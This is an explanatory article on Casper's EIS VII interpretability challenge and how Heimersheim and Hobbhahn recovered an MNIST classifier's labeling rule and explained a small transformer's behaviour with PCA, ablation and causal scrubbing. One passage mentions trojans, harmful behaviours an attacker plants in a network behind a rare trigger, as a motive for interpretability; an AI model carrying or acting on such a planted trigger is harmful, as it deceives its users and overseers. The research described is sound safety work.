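# Stephen Casper's EIS VII Challenge for Mechanistic Interpretability and Its Solutions

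## The task Casper set and what counted as solving it

The EIS VII challenge is a pair of puzzles in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, posted it on 18 February 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It was the seventh of twelve posts in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS), in which he argued that interpretability research should produce tools engineers can use.

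Casper wrote two short programs, called labeling functions, that each label an input 0 or 1, and kept both secret. He trained one small network on the labels from each program and released the networks. Solvers had to recover each program from the network trained on its labels and explain how the network arrives at its answers. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn recovered the first program that spring. They explained most of what the second network does but did not recover its program.

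### Inside a network, and how researchers test an explanation

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input, and a layer's activation is the list of its neurons' activations. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. Both of Casper's networks output a score, called a logit, for each label. The logit difference is the score for 1 minus the score for 0. The network predicts 1 when the difference is positive and 0 when it is negative.

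One of the two networks is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of text in a language model, integers in Casper's) and turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. It keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and each later component adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each position, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after attention and is a layer of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately.

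A layer of 200 neurons produces 200 numbers per input, too many to read by eye. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the activations vary most, so a researcher can plot each input as a point on a plane. A pattern in the plot may suggest an explanation, but the network might not use that pattern. Researchers test this with interventions such as ablation, in which they replace an activation with a fixed value, or with one resampled from another input, and see whether the output depends on it.

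*Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes a stricter test. Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a neuron registers only whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 10 with its activation on 4 should not change the network's behaviour. The researcher makes every such swap the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains.

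### Casper's complaints about the field

Casper led up to the challenge in his preceding post, where he criticised mechanistic interpretability as AI safety researchers practised it. Part of his criticism concerned how papers presented their results. One common technique synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Casper compared the clear images in a well-known paper with typical ones from a deep layer of an image network, which are much harder to describe. He argued that papers built around the best examples push the field towards methods that do well in the best case.

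Casper objected more seriously to the choice of tasks. Researchers picked problems with simple solutions and then explained how a network solved them. One team had studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. According to the team, the model finds the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The team's rule yields Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly gives Charlie, so the explanation covers the sentences the team had selected but not the model's wider ability. Casper added that researchers in this line of work did not explain in their papers how they chose a task, so they could have reported only the attempts that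 happened to work.

An easy task also lets the researcher avoid the hardest part of the work, which is coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism. In May 2023 Casper told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that mechanistic interpretability consists of forming such a hypothesis and then testing it. He thought testing was tractable, and gave causal scrubbing as an example, but he compared forming the hypothesis to problems that computer scientists have long known to be hard. It resembles program synthesis if the researcher starts from a description of the task. If they start from examples of inputs and outputs, it resembles program induction, the search for a compact program that generates those examples. If they start from the weights, it resembles translation from one programming language to another. Filan objected that an interpretability researcher has all of this information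 at once, including every weight. Casper agreed that this helps in practice, but knew of no theoretical result showing that it avoids the difficulty. He saw little prospect of the work scaling as long as people thought up hypotheses by hand, for problems where that was easy to do.

Finally, he complained that the field had produced no tools that could compete with other methods for finding and fixing faults in real systems. Critics were still making this point two years later. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) noted that Google DeepMind had deprioritised its work on the subject that March, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of it the following month. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview, attempts to use one family of techniques for practical purposes such as lie detection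 generally failed to outperform simpler methods, and the field has since begun to feel exciting again.

### Two precedents

The best example of a recovered algorithm at the time came from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 and 50 sum to 150, so the answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

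Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats addition as rotation. It places each number *a* at an angle *wa* on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, by representing the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs according to the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

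and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights then produce cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which peaks when *c* is the correct remainder. The network does this for five values of *k* at once, and the five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and interfere destructively elsewhere. When the team replaced the network's actual scores with a weighted sum of those five cosines, the error on unseen pairs went down. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

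Casper granted that this left little room for doubt about how the network worked, but he objected to the choice of problem. The researchers knew from the start that the network computed *a* + *b* modulo 113 and only had to find out how. Later work on a similar problem gives his worry some support, because the method that gave a clear answer for addition did not give one there. Small networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), their algorithm remained poorly characterised because researchers had analysed it with the form of Fourier transform that suits addition. Under that transform, the networks appear to use every frequency at once. The transform that suits multiplication removes this apparent complexity and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms.

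Knowing the task is also not enough to determine the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition problem.

The other precedent, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), works in the opposite direction, compiling a human-readable program directly into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to transformer parts. Operations on single elements become MLP layers, and operations that gather information across the sequence become attention heads. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each token as x or not x, and an attention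 head averages the marks. Because researchers know exactly what such a network does, they can use it to check the results of interpretability methods. But the network is compiled rather than trained, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their compiled models are not necessarily realistic.

Casper described his idea as similar to theirs. EIS VII also used a hidden program with a known author, but only to supply the labels, and ordinary training produced the weights. So Casper could compare a submitted program with his own, but he had no answer key for the mechanism and would have to judge the solvers' evidence.

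### The two networks and the hints

The first network is a small convolutional neural network, a type that slides learned filters across an image. Its inputs are 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Casper wrote a program that splits the images into two roughly equal groups by a rule he chose, instead of labeling each image with its digit. He trained the network on 50,000 images, and its output matches these labels on 95.58% of the test set. Solvers could download the images but not the labels. Casper revealed the network's accuracy, that the labels are binary, and that one sentence can describe the labeling function. He also attached a picture from the dataset that "may be helpful".

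Casper later regretted including the picture. That June, he reported in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that it had allowed one person to find the labeling function just by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability.

The second network is a one-layer transformer, for which Casper reused much of Nanda's code from the modular-addition project. It takes two integers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labels 97.27% of the other half correctly. His hints revealed far more about the labels than they had for the first network. He published two square images, one showing the correct label for every pair and the other showing the network's label, and said that the network's mistakes all lie near curved parts of the boundary between the 0s and the 1s.

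A commenter asked what purpose the network served if everyone could already see the correct labels. Casper replied that the goal was to find the program that explains the labels, and that he wanted solvers to find it with interpretability tools.

### What a winner had to submit

For each network, the winner would be the first person to send Casper the labeling function's program and a justified mechanistic explanation, for example as a notebook of runnable code. Casper pledged $500 per challenge and Nanda $250, for a total of $1,500 across the two challenges, to go to a high-impact charity of the winner's choice.

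Casper loosened the rules in the comments. When asked whether solvers could use older techniques such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, he said he thought any interpretability tool was acceptable. Solvers could even find the labeling function by non-mechanistic means and use it to locate the mechanism, as long as they submitted a mechanistic explanation with sufficient evidence. Casper, and possibly Nanda, would have the final say.

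This concession affects what a win would prove. Casper considered coming up with a hypothesis the hard step, and a solver who guesses the program from the labels, or from a helpful picture, has much of the hypothesis before examining the network. The remaining work is closer to testing the hypothesis, which Casper considered tractable. Judging a winning entry therefore requires examining both how the solvers arrived at their hypothesis and how well they confirmed it.

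### From a toy problem to AI safety

Casper claimed that solving either puzzle would be, to his knowledge, the first time anyone in AI safety's interpretability community had mechanistically explained how a network solved a task the researchers had not picked themselves. He also argued that these networks would probably be much easier to understand than a highly intelligent system in a high-stakes setting, so an approach that failed on them might not be "very promising for doing much heavy lifting with AI safety work".

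The argument assumes that small networks are easier in the ways that matter for interpretability. They are certainly easier to search. But Casper deliberately avoided simple labeling functions, and a network that fits arbitrary labels need not have the orderly internal structure that a larger one might learn from richer data. Casper left this open, asking readers whether larger systems, or systems trained to be interpretable, might be substantially easier to interpret.

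It also assumes that safety work calls for the same kind of understanding. Casper was concerned about dangers such as trojans, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and that appear only in response to a rare trigger. To catch a trojan, an engineer needs to find a particular mechanism but doesn't need to explain the rest of the network. In the interview, Filan compared useful interpretability tools to type checkers, which establish limited facts about a program without reconstructing what it does. Casper liked the idea, though he knew of few examples. A tool of that sort could be useful even if it failed the EIS VII challenge completely.

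The inference is weakest where it assumes that the network contains the program. Casper anticipated this objection. Neither network labels its test data perfectly, so neither has learned exactly the behaviour of its labeling function, and one might reasonably ask how anybody could find that function inside. He answered that this was "kind of the point", since the models engineers work with do not tend to learn a simple, elegant program. This is a fair defence of the challenge's realism, but it does not justify the inference. A network can reach 97% accuracy without containing anything that corresponds to the program's steps, and in that case even a perfect method would not find the program. A solver who failed to find it would have to show whether the tools were too weak or the program was absent.

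## Recovering the image classifier's labeling function

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both networks at a hackathon organised by Apart Research, an AI safety group, and submitted an early solution to the first puzzle at the end of the event. Heimersheim then added more tests and published *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* on 9 May 2023 under the username StefanHex.

The network reduces an image to 400 numbers with two convolutional layers, feeds these to a layer of 200 neurons, and computes each of the two logits as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Subtracting the weights for label 0 from those for label 1 gives a single weight per neuron, which shows how strongly that neuron pushes the network towards label 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with these 200 activations because the label depends on the image only through them.

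### From a V-shaped plot to a formula

They ran PCA on the layer and found that two directions captured about 90% of the variation. When they plotted the images along these directions, the points formed a V, with label 0 images at the corner and label 1 images along both arms.

The shape makes sense because the final layer separates the labels with a straight cut. If the images lay along a straight line with the 0s in the middle, no single cut would work. Bending the line at its middle puts the 0s on one side of a cut and both groups of 1s on the other. So the plot suggested that the network computed one quantity and gave label 1 to images at either extreme. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still had to identify the quantity.

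They then used feature visualization, the image-synthesis technique behind the best-case examples that Casper had criticised. The images for the PCA directions and the arms were hard to interpret. Those for individual neurons were clearer, and mostly showed either a "1" or its photographic negative. The neurons with a "1" contributed most to the right arm, and those with the negative contributed most to the left arm. Kola Ayonrinde, whom the post thanks, pointed out that every neuron that mattered pushed the network towards label 1, which suggests that the network defaults to label 0 when neither group responds strongly.

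They then turned to Casper's hint, a picture of a handwritten 1 from the dataset. On the plot, it lay further out along the right arm than any other image. They also looked up the image at the end of the left arm, but it was a 0 and didn't help. Eventually they tried the inverse of the hint image, made by subtracting each pixel value from 1, and it lined up with the left arm.

That left the exact formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn measured how similar an image was to a template by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products. They took an image's similarity to the hint image and subtracted its similarity to the inverse. Apart from a factor of two, the result is

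score = sum over all pixels of image × (hint image − 0.5).

They reached this by trial and error, checking whether each candidate formula separated the network's 0s from its 1s and how closely it tracked an image's position along the first PCA direction. Studying the internals helped most with the formula through the second check. Unlike a label, which only shows which side of a threshold an image falls on, the PCA position gave them a graded value for every image, so they could tell whether a new candidate improved on the last.

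Their final rule gives label 0 to images with a score between −17,305 and −7,762, about 29,000 images. Roughly 17,000 images score higher, which makes them the most similar to the "1", and 14,000 score lower. Both groups get label 1. (The post's summary mistakenly assigns label 0 to the extremes as well as the middle.) The rule matches 96.2% of the network's labels.

### The same rule written as a distance

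Casper later disclosed that he had written his program in terms of distance rather than similarity. It computed each image's L1 distance from the hint image, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a medium distance got label 0, and near or far images got label 1.

A short derivation shows that the two rules are nearly the same. Scale all pixels to run from 0 to 1, and write *x* for a pixel of the image and *h* for the corresponding pixel of the hint image. Whenever at least one of the two is exactly 0 or 1,

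|*x* − *h*| = *x* + *h* − 2*xh*.

If *h* is 0, both sides equal *x*, and if *h* is 1, both sides equal 1 − *x*. The same holds with *x* and *h* exchanged. The right-hand side can be rearranged as *h* − 2*x*(*h* − 0.5), and adding this up over all the pixels gives

distance = sum of the hint image − 2 × score.

The sum of the hint image does not depend on the image it is compared with, so the distance falls by 2 whenever the score rises by 1. A middle band of scores is therefore also a middle band of distances.

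Suppose the hint image has three pixels, (0, 1, 0), which sum to 1, and Casper's rule gives label 0 to distances between 0.5 and 2. By the formula, label 0 then corresponds to scores between −0.5 and 0.25.

| Image | Score | Distance, measured directly | 1 − 2 × score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1, 0), close to the hint | −0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.3 | 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0), blank | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
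| (1, 0, 1), the inverse | −0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = −1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 1 |

The formula fails only where both pixels are grey. If both are 0.5, the true difference is 0 but the formula gives 0.5, the largest possible error for a single pixel. Most MNIST pixels are pure black and the grey ones lie mainly along the edges of strokes, so the two rules disagree on few images.

The published thresholds are below −392, the lowest score a 784-pixel image can get with pixels between 0 and 1, so they must refer to images with pixels from 0 to 255, the scale of the raw files. Dividing by 255 gives about −68 and −30. An image therefore gets label 0 if its distance from the hint image exceeds the sum of the hint image's pixels by between about 61 and 136. A blank image's distance would exactly equal that sum, so it would count as near. What the solvers called similarity to a "1" therefore depends heavily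 on how little ink an image has outside the hint's stroke, and similarity to the inverse depends on how much it has there. This explains why a 0 appears at the end of the left arm, since a bold 0 has plenty of ink but leaves the middle of the picture empty.

The network matches Casper's labels on only 95.58% of the test images, so even his own program would agree with the network no more often than that on those images. An agreement of 96.2% is therefore consistent with a correct answer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reasoned that the remaining disagreement was plausibly the network's error, and did not expect a better simple rule to exist. Because of this limit, agreement alone could not have distinguished the true rule from a very similar one, but Casper confirmed their labeling function before they published it.

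### Testing the mechanism

Casper confirmed the rule, but this could not show that the network applies it in the proposed way. To test that, Heimersheim intervened on the 200 neurons after sorting them into 48 that detect the "1", 31 that detect its inverse, and 121 that have no effect.

He first tried setting the detectors to zero, which he expected to switch them off. When he did this to the inverse detectors, the network gave label 1 to almost every image. Their baseline was below zero, so setting them to zero raised them above the level they have when they detect nothing. Redwood Research had warned about this kind of problem when it introduced causal scrubbing. Researchers usually want to know whether a component carries information relevant to the task, but setting it to zero tests whether the network would work without it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still used zero ablation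 for its main experiments, though it acknowledged that zero is an arbitrary value for a network and repeated the experiments with average activations as a check.

Heimersheim then replaced each detector's activation with its lowest value anywhere in the dataset, which does correspond to detecting nothing. He divided the images into those more similar to the "1" and those more similar to the inverse. On the first group, disabling the "1" detectors cut agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, while disabling the inverse detectors barely changed it. On the second group, the results were reversed. A network that always answered 0 would be expected to score about 50%, because about half of the images originally had that label. The results are strong evidence that there are two groups of detectors, because if both contributed to a single general judgement, disabling either one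 should have reduced agreement across all the images.

For the causal scrubbing test, he used the score to divide the images into three regions: similar to the "1", similar to the inverse, and in between. The hypothesis implies that the "1" detectors are active only in the first region and the inverse detectors only in the second. He then swapped activations wherever this implied that the swap should not matter:

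- The 121 inactive neurons took their activations from any random image.
- Detectors that should have been inactive took theirs from another random image on which they should also have been inactive.
- Detectors that should have been active took theirs from an image with a similar score.

He made all these swaps at once. For an image in the middle region, the "1" detectors might take their activations from a bold 0, the inverse detectors from a thin 1, and the inactive neurons from a third digit. The network should still label the image 0. Between 93% and 94% of its labels stayed the same. The figure dropped below 93% only when he allowed the scores of the swapped images to differ by more than 1%.

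Heimersheim concluded that around 6% of the network's behaviour is incompatible with the hypothesis. Much of this is unsurprising, because the formula gives a different label from the network on 3.8% of images. On those images the test uses the wrong region, so it brings in activations from images with the other label, which will often change the network's output. Heimersheim did not break the 6% down by cause, but the rest could come from neurons in the wrong group, from images so close to a threshold that a small change moves them across it, or from some feature of the images that the score leaves out.

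This gap matters more than its size suggests, because an explanation that amounts to Casper's rule cannaccount for any of the network's mistakes. An engineer who wanted to know when the network fails would have to study the part that remains unexplained.

A higher score would not remove all of the test's limits. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post that tried the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known, showed that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between hypotheses with the same inputs and outputs. For example, the claim that part of a network sorts a list will pass whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. Similarly, Heimersheim's test supports the claim that certain neurons respond to the score, but it cannot show how the convolutional layers compute the score, which he did not try to explain.

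The same post reports a worse problem: a false hypothesis can pass because the swaps improve the network's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others, leaving the average error unchanged. In one example, the hypothesis that a program returns the second of two bits passed even though the program returns the first. Heimersheim avoided this by counting how many of the network's own labels changed. Each change counts against the hypothesis, even if the new label is correct, so gains and losses cannot cancel out.

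More generally, passing such tests may not single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation, and found that several incompatible algorithms could pass the same causal test perfectly. Heimersheim's account could have this problem in its details, such as which of the less important neurons belong to which group. The division into two groups seems less likely to be wrong, because the network behaved so differently when he disabled each group.

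### How much the hint gave away

Casper called the solution a "clear win" for mechanistic interpretability. He had not chosen the task to suit the method, yet the network had developed a coherent solution that was easy to explain. He found the causal scrubbing the most compelling evidence and counted the result as a success for that technique too.

The hint complicates this, because the picture Casper attached was the image that his program compared every other image with. Anyone who guessed this could compute each image's distance from it, plot the network's answers against that distance, and see the three bands without looking at any neurons. Casper later regretted the hint because one person had needed no mechanistic tools, but he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

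Their procedure gives some support to his confidence. The neuron visualizations would have led them to a "1" and its inverse even without the hint. The hint image comes from the dataset and lay at the end of the right arm, so they could have found it by looking up the most extreme image there, as they did for the left arm. They would still have had to guess that the template was this particular 1 rather than an average of many, though their check against the PCA direction would probably have favoured it. Nobody can rerun the attempt without the hint, and the most extreme image is not always the template, since the one on the left arm led to a dead end.

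The methods therefore deserve only modest credit for recovering the rule, which was possible here without them, and more for explaining the mechanism. Nothing in the hint indicated that label 1 covered two opposite kinds of image, or that separate groups of neurons detected them, and someone who studied only the network's outputs could not have learned about the separate groups. The tools were also quite ordinary. A reader of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* was impressed that PCA and "staring at activations" had been enough to get so far.

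They may have been enough because the labels depend on a single number for each image. Researchers at Anthropic reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that networks trained on MNIST become poorly understood once they have a hidden layer, whose neurons "appear inscrutable". The researchers found the problem harder than expected and moved on to language models. Casper's network has several hidden layers and was still readable, but it only had to place each image on one scale, which would not be enough to tell ten digits apart. Two PCA directions captured most of what the network's last hidden layer did.

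## Explaining the transformer without recovering its labeling function

Casper's second labeling function does not fit into one sentence. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, and keeps a running total *z* that starts at 0. Casper published the code after Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had submitted their solution. It has four steps:

1. If *x*² < 200√*y*, add 3.
2. If *y*² < 600√*x*, subtract 2.
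3. Take the integer part of *x*^1.5, find its remainder after division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
4. If *z* is now below −3 and *y* < 133 − *x*, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final total is negative and 1 otherwise.

In Casper's picture of the labels, *x* runs down the side and *y* runs across, so each row has a single value of *x*. Steps 1 and 2 produce curved boundaries, and step 4 produces a straight diagonal one. Step 3 adds a whole number between −5 and 2 that depends only on *x*. This number changes erratically from row to row, which gives the picture irregular horizontal bars.

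In the row *x* = 40, *x*² is 1,600, so the condition in step 1 holds when √*y* exceeds 8, from *y* = 65 onwards. The condition in step 2 holds up to *y* = 61, because 600√40 is about 3,795, which lies between 61² and 62². For step 3, 40^1.5 is about 252.98, and 252 leaves a remainder of 4, so the step adds −1. The total never drops below −3, so step 4 has no effect. The label changes from 0 to 1 between *y* = 64 and *y* = 65.

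The curves barely move over the next two rows, but step 3 changes the pattern:

| *x* | Step 3 adds | *y* | Final *z* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1 | 0–61 | −3 | 0 |
| 40 | −1 | 62–64 | −1 | 0 |
| 40 | −1 | 65–112 | 2 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 0–61 | −1 | 0 |
| 41 | 1 | 62–70 | 1 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 71–112 | 4 | 1 |
| 42 | −5 | 0–62 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 42 | −5 | 63–77 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 42 | −5 | 78–112 | −2 | 0 |

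In row 42, step 4 raises the total by 5.5 for every *y* up to 77, enough to turn the middle stretch into 1s. In row 46, step 3 adds 2, the total never goes negative, and the whole row is 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had only the network and the two label pictures from Casper's hints. Heimersheim published their analysis on 25 May 2023, again as StefanHex. The pair had spent about 24 working hours on each of the two challenges, and Heimersheim spent a couple more days on tests and writing. On the transformer, they studied the attention patterns, swapped attention results between inputs and ablated MLP neurons, among other things, before they found structure in the embeddings, the vectors the network uses to represent numbers.

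Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reported that the network labels 98.6% of all 12,769 pairs correctly. Casper's figure of 97.27% covers only the half he kept out of training. If the network were perfect on the other half, the average would be 98.6%. A commenter who ran the network measured 99.7% on the training pairs and 97.5% on the rest, which gives the same average. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could not measure the two halves separately because they did not know which pairs Casper had trained on.

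### Fixing the attention

The transformer receives three tokens, *x*, *y* and a third that is always 113, and gives its answer at the third position. It has eight attention heads, a residual stream of 128 numbers per position and 1,024 MLP neurons. The third token never changes, so the residual stream at its position contains no information about *x* or *y* until the attention heads move it there.

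The weight an attention head gives each position normally depends on the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw no obvious pattern in these weights, so they replaced each head's weights with their average over all pairs. The resulting fixed-attention model gave the same label as the full model on 92.9% of pairs, and the correct label on 92.7%. They concluded that attention does not play a large role. This somewhat overstates the result, since fixing the weights increases the number of mistakes from about 180 to about 930.

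The gain is that the fixed-attention model is much simpler to analyse. Each head now adds a fixed mixture of what is at the three positions, so the residual stream at the third position is a plain sum:

residual stream = constant + **a**(*x*) + **b**(*y*)

Here **a**(*x*) and **b**(*y*) are lists of 128 numbers that depend only on *x* and only on *y*, respectively. **a**(*x*) is the sum of eight terms, one per head. Each term is the embedding of *x* passed through the weights with which that head copies information, then multiplied by the head's average attention to the first position. **b**(*y*) is computed the same way from the embedding of *y* and the average attention to the second position. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called these sums extended embeddings.

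### Two filters and an AND

They then ran PCA on the residual stream after attention and coloured each pair by the network's label. To their surprise, the first two components already separated the labels almost completely. To be labelled 1, a pair had to be on the correct side of two straight boundaries. They named the two directions that mattered α and β.

In the fixed-attention model, a pair's position along each direction is again a sum of a term for *x* and a term for *y*. Writing *t* for the thresholds, the network outputs 1 when

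*a*α(*x*) + *b*α(*y*) > *t*α  and  *a*β(*x*) + *b*β(*y*) > *t*β.

Each of the four terms is a list with one entry per token. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called each sum a filter, because it can be drawn as an image with one value for every pair.

For *x* = 40, the two *x* entries are fixed numbers, so the network only has to compare the *y* entries with that row's two cut-offs. To label the row correctly, both comparisons must succeed from *y* = 65 onward, and at least one must fail for every smaller *y*. This procedure never squares 40 or takes the root of 65. In row 42, only *y* = 63 to 77 should be labeled 1. Two filters can produce this if one passes its threshold at 63 and the other drops below its threshold at 78.

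The MLP combines the filters. As in the image classifier, the last step can only make one straight cut, and no single cut isolates a region bounded by two lines at an angle. After the MLP adds its output, a PCA plot shows the labels separated by one straight boundary. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described this as a standard and not particularly impressive task for an MLP.

A later measurement shows that the step is needed. In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), part of his own attempt to explain the network, Rick Goldstein fitted a single straight cut to the full model's residual stream before the MLP. The cut could use all 128 dimensions but matched only 85.2% of the model's labels. This surprised Goldstein, because PCA had worked well on the same activations. The AND explains the low figure, since Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used two cuts and matched 97.4%.

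Their agreement figures refer to different models and different sets of labels:

| Labels from | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Correct labels | 98.6% |
| Fixed-attention model | Correct labels | 92.7% |
| Fixed-attention model | Full model | 92.9% |
| α AND β, measured in the full model | Full model | 97.4% |
| α AND β, measured in the fixed-attention model | Fixed-attention model | 97.9% |
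| α AND β, measured in the fixed-attention model | Full model | 91.5% |

The 97.4% figure supports the claim that the full model's labels depend on two directions and an AND, but it is not evidence of how the model computes a pair's position along those directions. Only the filters account for every step from the two input numbers to a label, and they match the full model on 91.5% of pairs, leaving nearly 1,100 unexplained.

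Heimersheim and Hobbhahn summed up the filters as a compressed memory in which four lists of 114 numbers reproduce at least 91.5% of the data. The lists contain only 456 numbers, compared with 12,769 labels. But a label takes one bit and a network weight commonly takes 32, so at that precision the lists would take up slightly more space than the labels. They would save space only if less precise values worked, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not test.

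They also made a small mistake in describing the lists as two matrices of rank one. A matrix whose entries are each the sum of an *x* term and a *y* term has rank at most two. For example, if the *x* and *y* terms both take the values 0 and 1, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 2), which are not multiples of the same row, as rank one requires. The count of four lists is still right.

### Testing the explanation

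Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began by adding random vectors to the fixed-attention model's residual stream. If the two boundaries determine the label, a pair's label should change when the added vector pushes the pair across one of them. This prediction held for small shifts but quickly failed for large ones. They found this reasonable, because large shifts produce activations the network never encounters, and the MLP approximates an AND only on those it does encounter.

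They also found that pairs with the same value on one filter lie on a line parallel to that filter's boundary in the PCA plot, but this is weak evidence. A filter's value is by construction the pair's position along α or β in the fixed-attention model, apart from a constant, so this check could have exposed an arithmetic error but not a wrong theory of the network.

The causal scrubbing test was more demanding. They rewrote the 128 numbers of the residual stream as positions along 128 PCA directions, a change that loses no information, and then made the swaps that their hypothesis permits:

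- They replaced the values along the 126 directions that should not matter with values from other pairs.
- They replaced each value along the two remaining directions with another on the same side of its threshold.
- Where one filter was below its threshold, they replaced the other filter's value with any value at all, since the label should be 0 either way.

In the last kind of swap, if both filters start below their thresholds, replacing α's value may raise it above its threshold. β's value can then no longer be replaced freely, because raising it above its threshold too would change the label to 1. So they had to recompute which filters were above their thresholds before making the second replacement.

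| Swaps | Full model | Fixed-attention model |
|---|---|---|
| All directions except two | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| All directions except three | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All except two, plus same-side swaps | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Every permitted swap | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Once the same-side swaps are in place, adding the free swaps, which are specific to an AND, reduces performance by almost nothing. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the two directions in the proposed way. Most of the drop in performance has other causes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attributed one to two points to leaving out a third direction, and two to three points to treating each filter as simply on or off.

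It is unclear what the percentages measure. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn presented them as agreement with the correct labels, with a maximum of 98.6% for the full model. But one entry is 99.3%, which would require the swaps to have accidentally corrected about half of the network's mistakes. Their summary instead defines performance as the share of labels that match those of the unmodified full model. This definition fits the numbers better. Under it, the maximum would be 100% for the full model and 92.9% for the fixed-attention model, and they did give 92.9% as the latter's maximum, although that model labels only 92.7% of pairs correctly. Making every swap would then lower the full model's score by 5.9 points, compared with the loss of around 4 that they reported, and the result would be about as good as the 93–94% for the image classifier.

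Few explanations do this well on causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still counts it as one of the two popular ways to validate an explanation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies networks trained to be easier to interpret, reports that its explanations are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages. The networks in that study performed more varied tasks than labeling pairs of numbers, so the comparison is loose.

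The bigger limit is that the test covered only half of the explanation. As Redwood Research designed it, causal scrubbing starts at the output and works back through the network to the inputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn stopped at the residual stream. They noted that they could also have swapped inputs with the same filter values, but they did not try it. The test therefore supports their account of how the network gets from the residual stream to the label, but it did not test their account of how the network gets from *x* and *y* to the residual stream.

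That untested step includes attention, and fixing the attention weights lowers the share of correct labels from 98.6% to 92.7%. They suspected that the changing weights act as noise, slightly altering the mixture of *x* and *y*. If so, the full model has memorised the altered mixtures, and a network trained with fixed attention could do almost as well. They predicted that the fixed-attention model's mistakes would lie near a threshold, and a plot showed that they did. But mistakes would also appear there if attention supplied useful detail about close cases and fixing the weights removed it. They acknowledged that the plot was not conclusive. Goldstein later reproduced the 92.9% figure in *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* and recovered most of the missing agreement by letting two of the eight heads vary.

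### The argument that the program is not there

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find Casper's program, and argued that nobody could recover it from the weights. They thought the network had memorised the shapes in the label picture rather than learned any equations. In their view, it had mostly memorised the training pairs and labelled most of the others by interpolation, that is, by their closeness to remembered examples. If so, nothing inside the network corresponds to the program that produced the labels.

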